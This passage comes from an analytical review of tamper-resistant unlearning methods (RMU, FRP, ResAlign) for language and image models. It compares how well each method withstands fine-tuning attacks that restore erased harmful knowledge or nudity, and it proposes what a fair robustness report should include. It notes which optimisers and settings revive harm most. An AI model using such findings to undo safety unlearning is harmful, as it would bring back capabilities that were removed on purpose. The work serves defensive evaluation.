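| Both sets, Adagrad at $10^{-4}$ | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |

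RMU looks like the most resistant method after fine-tuning on either set alone, but it is by far the least resistant after one pass over both. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, since a pass over the forget set takes only about 50 steps. Even so, a researcher who ran only one of the shorter tests would have recommended the wrong method for resisting the longer one.

The optimiser matters just as much. SGD restored almost no harm for any method, so testing with SGD alone would make all three look robust. Adagrad, at the same learning rate, brought RMU's score to 0.597. More aggressive settings do not always make a test harder. Raising AdamW's learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ reduced RMU's score from 0.461 to 0.134, because the training damaged the model, whose utility fell from 0.587 to 0.445.

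Chen and colleagues exclude any setting in which no method regained at least 0.10. In all eight remaining settings, FRP had the lowest extraction strength of the three unlearning methods. The rule makes sense for comparing resistance to an adversary, who would try another attack if one failed. But it discards evidence relevant to ordinary users, including the retain-set run, in which RMU did better than FRP.

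Even the retain-set result is uncertain. In the main experiments, the score of a different RMU model for the same task rose from 0.056 to 0.291 after fine-tuning on the retain set. Two models unlearned with the same method can therefore behave very differently, and Chen and colleagues used one random seed throughout.

After the longest attack, of ten passes, the reference model reached 0.365 although it had never seen the forget set beforehand. Much of every method's final score therefore reflects new learning. FRP's score was still twice as high, which suggests that it had kept some of the old knowledge.

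It is also hard to know in advance which attack will be strongest. Xiao and colleagues designed one that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on 80% of the forgotten facts. They call this a strictly stronger threat than ordinary relearning. Yet when the model had been unlearned with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU combined, the new attack raised cybersecurity accuracy to only 28.7%, compared with 31.6% for the ordinary attack. On biology, the new attack reached a slightly higher accuracy, 28.0% compared with 26.4%. A careful evaluation would run both attacks and report the higher accuracy for each model.

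### What resistance costs

A developer can often make a model more resistant by damaging it, as TAR's loss of accuracy on harmless subjects illustrates. With FRP, the damage grows as more weights are pruned. When Chen and colleagues pruned 0.5% of the weights in the MLP modules, utility was 0.544 and extraction strength after retain-set fine-tuning was 0.219. Pruning 3% lowered these to 0.408 and 0.100, and pruning 10% lowered them to 0.143 and 0.064. The reference model had a utility of 0.593, so the most resistant version had lost about three quarters of its ordinary ability. Reporting results at several settings is more useful than reporting one, because developers can then decide how much ability to give up.

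ResAlign's effect on ordinary image quality looks much smaller. Its FID was 18.18, slightly worse than the original Stable Diffusion's 16.90. The match between prompt and picture hardly changed, with a CLIP score of 31.03 for ResAlign and 31.17 for the original. ESD had a better FID (16.88) than ResAlign but followed prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 30.26.

The loss of image quality seems to come from the ordinary unlearning objective rather than the simulated fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues removed the simulated fine-tuning and kept only that objective, FID was 18.24, slightly worse than for the full method. A developer who already accepts the loss of quality from unlearning therefore gets the extra resistance with almost no further worsening of FID.

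These figures may overstate how well ResAlign makes harmless pictures in general. Li and colleagues calculated FID and CLIP scores with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They had also trained ResAlign to match the original model on 140 prompts, some of which came from COCO. ResAlign may have lost more of its ordinary ability on other kinds of prompts, as the weaker composition scores in *Erasure or Erosion?* suggest.

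#### Learning harmless subjects

Someone who fine-tunes a released model also needs it to learn. ResAlign learned a particular dog almost as well as the original model did. In three more tests, Li and colleagues used a separate vision model to score how closely the new pictures resembled the training pictures. ResAlign scored lower than the original on Pokémon characters (0.433 against 0.455) and individual faces (0.551 against 0.567), but higher on painting styles (0.179 against 0.161).

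None of the losses exceeds 5%, which is good evidence that ResAlign does not resist harm by blocking all learning. However, the four subjects are fairly remote from the erased one. Resistance is most likely to hinder harmless uses that depend on pictures of the body, such as an artist teaching a model life drawing or a doctor making anatomical illustrations, so tests of harmless learning should include subjects close to the erased one.

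#### Distorted pictures and milder losses

ResAlign's lowest harm scores come from gradient ascent, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can distort pictures generated from harmful prompts and from prompts similar to them. IP does not measure this distortion, so a picture too distorted to show anything counts as a success, just as a good picture of a clothed person does.

The distortion could affect people who asked for nothing improper. Li and colleagues note that all the prompts in the full I2P benchmark had led to unsafe pictures when real users tried them, but only about 1.5% are explicitly labelled toxic, so someone who types one of the others may just want a portrait.

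A developer can avoid the problem by using a different harmful loss in the same objective. Li and colleagues tried the ESD loss and the loss from Concept Ablation (CA), Kumari et al.'s substitute-concept method, and fine-tuned both resulting models with LoRA. The fairest comparison is with their LoRA tests of the gradient-ascent version, which covered seven learning-rate settings.

| Harmful loss in ResAlign | IP before fine-tuning | IP after DreamBench++ | IP after DiffusionDB |
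|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.001 | 0.001–0.018 | 0.043–0.069 |
| ESD | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.118 |
| CA | 0.123 | 0.161 | 0.167 |

The milder losses leave more harm, at least 1.7 times as much with the ESD loss and 2.4 times with the CA loss after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. Most of that difference was present before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that the ESD and CA losses may be harder to optimise. On DiffusionDB, the CA version regained less harm than the ESD version (0.044 against 0.057) but ended with more, so a developer who looked only at the increase would choose the less safe model.

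These LoRA figures are not directly comparable with the main results for ordinary ESD or AdvUnlearn, which come from full fine-tuning. Measuring how much resistance remains without distorted images would require testing all the models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The choice of loss also depends on the product. For a children's drawing tool, a few spoiled pictures may be acceptable in exchange for a much lower rate of nudity. An illustrator might prefer the ESD version, which is meant to produce a safe, usable picture from a risky prompt.

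### What a fair report would contain

A fair report on a method's resistance would give harm before and after fine-tuning, so that readers can see both the level of harm and how much it rose. It would repeat the test with several data sources, optimisers and lengths of training, including at least one setting known to restore harm in an ordinary unlearned model. It would also measure the model's ordinary ability and its ability to learn harmless tasks. It would include a model trained without the forget set, to show how much of the harm after fine-tuning is newly learned. The table shows how much of this the published tests of three methods cover.

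| Measure | ResAlign | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | FRP on TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before and after | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never-trained reference | No | No | Yes |
| Range of fine-tuning | Wide for harmless data, narrower for explicit pictures | Two kinds of attack | Wide |
| Ordinary ability | Image quality and match to prompt | General knowledge and loss on Wikipedia text | Nine tests combined |
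| Learning harmless tasks | Four subjects or styles | No | No |

The never-trained reference is the hardest item to supply for a large model, but TOFU suggests an easier way to get one. The dataset describes invented authors, so a model learns about them only through fine-tuning, and a researcher can make the reference by leaving some of them out. The same design would work for images. A researcher could teach Stable Diffusion several invented characters and erase one with ResAlign, then teach a second copy only the other characters. Fine-tuning both models on the erased character would allow a comparison of how quickly the first relearns it and the second learns it.
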